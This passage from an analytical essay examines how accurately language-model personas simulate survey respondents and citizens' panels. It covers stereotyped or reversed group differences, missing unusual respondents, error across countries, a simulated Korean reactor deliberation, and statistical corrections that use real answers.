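A simulation can match the public overall and still give wrong results as soon as someone changes the weights. Hou and Wang describe two equal groups with real support of 30% and 70%, and a simulation in which both groups show 50%. The overall figure is exactly right and the 40-point difference between the groups has vanished. The opposite fault is a simulation that turns the groups into stereotypes, with support of, say, 10% and 90%. If a developer then adopts a constituency in which the first group makes up 80%, the three sets of answers give different results:

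| Answers | Support in the two groups | Overall, groups equal | Overall, 80% first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 30%, 70% | 50% | 38% |
| Groups too alike | 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Groups stereotyped | 10%, 90% | 50% | 26% |

The weights have no effect in the second row and twice the effect they should have in the third. Both simulations would have passed a check against the original population.

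Stereotyped groups naturally result from how models play personas. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas, each from one respondent to the European Social Survey, and compared each persona's simulated answers to 15 questions with the respondent's own. The personas were unusually detailed, giving the respondent's country, nine facts about their life and 21 personal values. In real people, these attributes explained 19% of the variation in answers. In the simulated answers, they explained an amount of variation equal to 62% of all human variation with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini.

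Real people with the same profile disagree, but the models tended to give the profile's typical answer. This badly distorts preference shares. Suppose that 60% of one cell and 45% of another choose $o_1$. If every persona gives its cell's more common answer, the simulated shares are 100% and 0%. The simulation turns a 15-point difference between the cells into a 100-point difference, so shifting weight from one cell to the other moves the total almost seven times as far as it should.

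The distortion also depends on the model and on the kind of attribute. Suchecki and Florès divided the explained variation between three kinds, with 1 standing for all the variation in real answers:

| Attributes | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| Demographics and circumstances | 0.059 | 0.221 | 0.081 |
| Personal values | 0.072 | 0.310 | 0.351 |

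Typical differences between groups grow with the square root of these figures. Gemini therefore roughly doubled the differences between demographic groups, while GPT-5-mini shrank those between countries by about a fifth. Both models roughly doubled the differences linked to personal values, a reason to be cautious about personas built from values, such as those of Abels and colleagues.

Average answers shifted too, typically by about half a standard deviation. For example, 20.1% of the real respondents had no interest at all in politics, compared with 0.1% of the simulated ones. To restore the real figure, a researcher would have to give the few uninterested personas about 200 times their original weight, far more than demographic weights would give them.

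The worst case is when the personas reverse a real difference between groups, because correcting the weights then moves the total in the wrong direction. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between demographic groups on their eight questions. The personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10. One question asked whether to protect the environment through tougher penalties or voluntary efforts. Real Koreans aged 60 and over favoured penalties slightly more than those under 30 (53% to 49%), but the older personas favoured them less than the younger ones (32% to 39%). Giving the older personas more weight would therefore lower the simulated share favouring penalties when it should raise it.

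Other tests have found more reliable directions. Doudkin compared simulated and real answers for 30 narrow demographic groups of Americans and found that the models put the groups in roughly the right order, though this was probably easier because Doudkin chose groups with a wide range of answers. The levels were wrong by about 4.5 points per option, so both models did worse than a forecast that gave every group the national average, with errors of 6.1 and 5.1 points against 4.9. When Doudkin measured the error in ten of the groups and subtracted it from the rest, the models' errors fell to 4.4 and 2.8 points. The personas contained information about how groups differ, but it became useful only after real answers were used to correct the levels. Doudkin has a commercial interest in simulated panels, which makes the unfavourable results somewhat more convincing.

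Differences in topic may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Doudkin's questions were about life events and media use, which depend fairly predictably on age and education. The Korean questions were choices between two reasonable policies, which are closer to what a target utility requires.

### Whole respondents

A simulated population can match every percentage and still contain unrealistic combinations of views. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* measures this problem with the *respondent coverage gap*. It treats each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and finds the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. The gap is the 95th percentile of these distances divided by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person. A gap of 1 means that the simulated group resembles the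 real one as closely as a second sample of real people would.

All six models in the study scored above 1. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which played the citizens in the American assembly, scored about 1.28 on both of the surveys tested. In the other direction, Llama's simulated respondents were closer to their nearest real person than real people are to each other, scoring 0.72 on the World Values Survey. Llama therefore seems to have produced many versions of typical people and few unusual ones. Adjusting each question's percentages to match the human ones lowered the 1.28 on that survey only to 1.15.

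Reweighting can't bring back the missing unusual people, and producing more simulated respondents helps very slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that size still scored between 1.09 and 1.13. The researchers roughly extrapolate that closing the gap would take at least half a million simulated respondents per demographic group.

The links between simulated people's views also tend to be too strong. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, on 52 attitude questions. The personas' attitudes were substantially easier to predict from one another than real people's, and demographic traits accounted for far more of the connection. Changing the weight of one demographic group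 in such a simulation would probably move many preferences too far at once.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, examined whether a group that scores high on one World Values Survey question, such as liberals, Germans or older people, also scores high on another. This bears directly on weighting, because weighting moves influence between groups. The researchers had a model answer for ten groups in two ways, by telling it which group to represent and by using versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts by the group's members. They compared the simulated correlations between questions with the real ones, on a scale where 0 means no resemblance and a second half of the human sample scores 0.999. Prompting scored 0.63 and fine-tuning 0.59.

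Fine-tuning gave clearly better percentages on single questions without improving the pattern of group differences. The study used only Phi-3-mini, a small and fairly old model, and larger models may do better.

### Other countries

Response error varies between countries, so changing the constituency changes the response error as well as the composition. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses the size of this error as a number of respondents. A simulation is worth $r$ respondents if its predictions are on average as accurate as estimates from a random sample of $r$ real people. On a question that divides people evenly, the typical error is then $0.5/\sqrt{r}$.

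Sixteen models estimated the percentage of people choosing each answer to 961 questions from established surveys. Their estimates were about as accurate as random samples of 6 to 23 respondents, with typical errors of 20 to 10 percentage points, respectively. The best model matched a sample of only 13 to 17 respondents on the surveys of Africa and Latin America and on a collection of questions from around the world. On recent polls, mostly from the United States and Western Europe, it matched a sample of 49, with an error of about 7 points.

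A developer who changes from American weights to world weights therefore gives more influence to people whom the models simulate less accurately. That is a good reason to collect real answers from those people first, rather than leave them out.

In the largest comparison across countries, Fadong Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated the economic preferences of people from 74 countries and compared the answers with those of the 67,201 real respondents on whom the simulations were based. According to Hou and Wang's account of the study, the simulation agreed with the human data on 77.8% of the links between preferences and demographic traits, but on only 48.1% of the links with cultural dimensions. Reweighting age groups may therefore have roughly the right effect on these preferences, but reweighting cultures is much less dependable.

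Naming a persona's country does help models simulate differences between countries. Suchecki and Florès cite a study of the European Social Survey in which adding the country to the persona raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from about zero to 0.52.

### Simulated deliberation against a real one

Adding a discussion to Mazeika and colleagues' assembly would make it look more like a real citizens' assembly, and a Korean case shows whether it would also make the result more accurate. In 2017 South Korea asked a citizens' panel whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Officials surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it studied the arguments, and after a three-day meeting.

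Jang and colleagues recreated this with 498 simulated citizens for each of six models. They built each one from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real person in the first survey, and chose these people to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. The composition was therefore about as good as weighting could have made it. The simulated citizens read short summaries of both sides' arguments, then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six. The table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who took a side:

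| | At first | After reading | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| Range across the six models | 29% to 89% | 34% to 63% | 31% to 49% |

The real panel recommended finishing the reactors, but with every model, a majority of the simulated citizens ended up opposing it. The models correctly named the real outcome when asked directly.

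The discussions seemed to matter little. Jang and colleagues repeated the exercise with each simulated citizen seeing only its own earlier statements, and the final percentages differed from those after a discussion by at most 9 points. They also showed the simulated citizens the same argument under different labels. In all six models, fewer citizens changed sides when the argument was labeled as another participant's than when it had no label. When it was labeled as the citizen's own previous turn, 81% to 93% changed sides.

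The simulation was much simpler than the real meeting, which had expert speakers, moderators and three days of conversation. Each simulated citizen was based on only five facts about a person. The models also did better on group differences in this test than on the Korean policy questions, usually identifying which of two groups was more in favour of resuming construction. Still, the test does not support the idea that a round of simulated discussion would make up for inaccurate answers.

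### Better profiles and better models

Models simulate people considerably better when they are given more information about them. In a 2026 study that Hou and Wang describe, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed and surveyed 1,052 American adults, then had models answer new questions from the General Social Survey for each of them. The models gave the person's own answer 60.4% of the time with demographic profiles alone and 72.8% of the time with the interviews and survey responses. People who took the survey twice repeated their own answers only 79.5% of the time, so the richer profiles closed almost two thirds of the gap between demographic profiles alone and that practical ceiling.

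A developer could interview each person once, use the resulting profiles to simulate their answers to thousands of questions, and weight the profiles like any other human sample. But interviews cost money, and the gains were weaker when the models predicted choices with real money at stake. Questions about asteroids and kayaks are even further from what the interviews covered.

Training on data about the groups also helps. In tests by Williams and colleagues, the Reddit-trained versions predicted all ten groups' answers better than the ordinary model did. Hou and Wang cite a 2025 study by Joseph Suh and colleagues in which training on real survey results improved predictions of how American groups would answer some new questions.

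Newer and larger models are also more accurate. In Bang and colleagues' tests on the established surveys, five small open models were each worth 6 to 8 respondents, compared with 21 for GPT-6-astra and 23 for Claude Fable 5.2. But combining models adds almost nothing. If their errors had been unrelated, combining all sixteen would have been worth 207 respondents, but the best combination was worth about 25. When the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence that a simulated share is right.

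Adding a few real poll results helps much more. Bang and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 how twenty groups of Americans, such as women or Trump voters, had answered recent poll questions. Its estimates were as informative as answers from 27 respondents in the group. When the prompt included the real result for the whole population, they were as informative as answers from 163. The model's errors for a group and for the whole country are closely related, so giving it the true national figure corrects much of its error for the group. This is promising for reweighting, which needs accurate figures for each group, but someone must still poll the public first.

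### Correcting the answers with real people

Averaging is the crudest way to combine real and simulated answers, and the usual statistical rule for it gives the simulation far too much weight because it considers only each source's sampling noise. Hou and Wang give an example equivalent to 100 real and 2,500 simulated answers on an evenly divided question, with the simulation off by 10 percentage points. The usual rule would give the simulation 96% of the weight, but accounting for its systematic error reduces this to 20%. In Bang and colleagues' terms, the 2,500 simulated answers are worth about 25 people.

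A better method is the rectification described earlier, with one addition, a number $\lambda$ that controls how far to trust the model:

$$\hat{\theta} = \lambda\,\bar{f} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \lambda f_i\right)$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the model's average prediction over a large set of real people's profiles, $y_i$ is a real person's answer and $f_i$ is the model's prediction for that person. With $\lambda = 1$, the second term is the average of the residuals, $y_i - f_i$. If the model predicts 60% on average and people's answers average 10 points below its predictions for them, the estimate with $\lambda = 1$ is 50%.

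The estimate is right on average, however bad the model is, if both sets of people are random samples of the population and the researcher fixes $\lambda$ in advance. The model's average prediction is added for one set and subtracted for the other, so the two terms cancel on average. A poor model only makes the estimate noisier. When the human answers come from volunteers, the guarantee depends on further assumptions about who volunteers.

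In Hou and Wang's example, 100 people answer a question and the researcher has the profiles of another 900 who don't. Individual answers have a variance of 0.25, the predictions have a variance of 0.09, and the covariance between the two is also 0.09. The best $\lambda$ is 0.90, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{0.25 - 2(0.9)(0.09) + (0.9)^2(0.09)}{100} + \frac{(0.9)^2(0.09)}{900} = 0.00169$$

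The 100 answers alone would give a variance of 0.0025. The corrected estimate has a variance of 0.00169, which makes it as precise as an estimate from about 148 people (0.25/0.00169). The 900 profiles have to describe additional real people, because asking the model again about the same profiles adds nothing.

Choosing $\lambda$ well matters most when predictions are weak. The earlier version of the formula sets $\lambda$ to 1, which is why a model that was right about only 70% of individuals made 100 people as informative as 83. With $\lambda$ at 0.4 and plenty of profiles, the same predictions make those 100 people as informative as 119. Hou and Wang report a similar contrast from *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. For one measure of diet, the tuned correction added about 14% to the effective sample size, while the untuned version reduced precision.

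The correction applies to one figure at a time. In the earlier simulation, both groups show 50% support, but the real figures are 30% and 70%. In a sample with equal numbers from each group, the residuals are −20 and +20 points and average zero, so correcting the overall share changes nothing. If the developer then gives the first group 80% of the weight, the result is still 50%, when it should be 38%. To reweight safely, the developer needs residuals for each group, or a multilevel model that estimates them. In Kim's comparison, real answers made simulated ones useful in such a model.

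A residual measured on one question doesn't carry over to another either, so a developer would need real answers to every question behind the target. Bang and colleagues found that real results from half of a survey improved a model's estimates for the other half, from being worth 31 respondents to being worth about 50. That improvement is an average and isn't guaranteed for any single question. In their tests on the established surveys, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

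A developer with a limited budget could start with the questions where an error would reverse the ranking of two outcomes. A simulation that is as informative as 25 respondents is typically off by about 10 percentage points on a closely divided question, so a simulated share between 40% and 60% is weak evidence of which outcome the public prefers.
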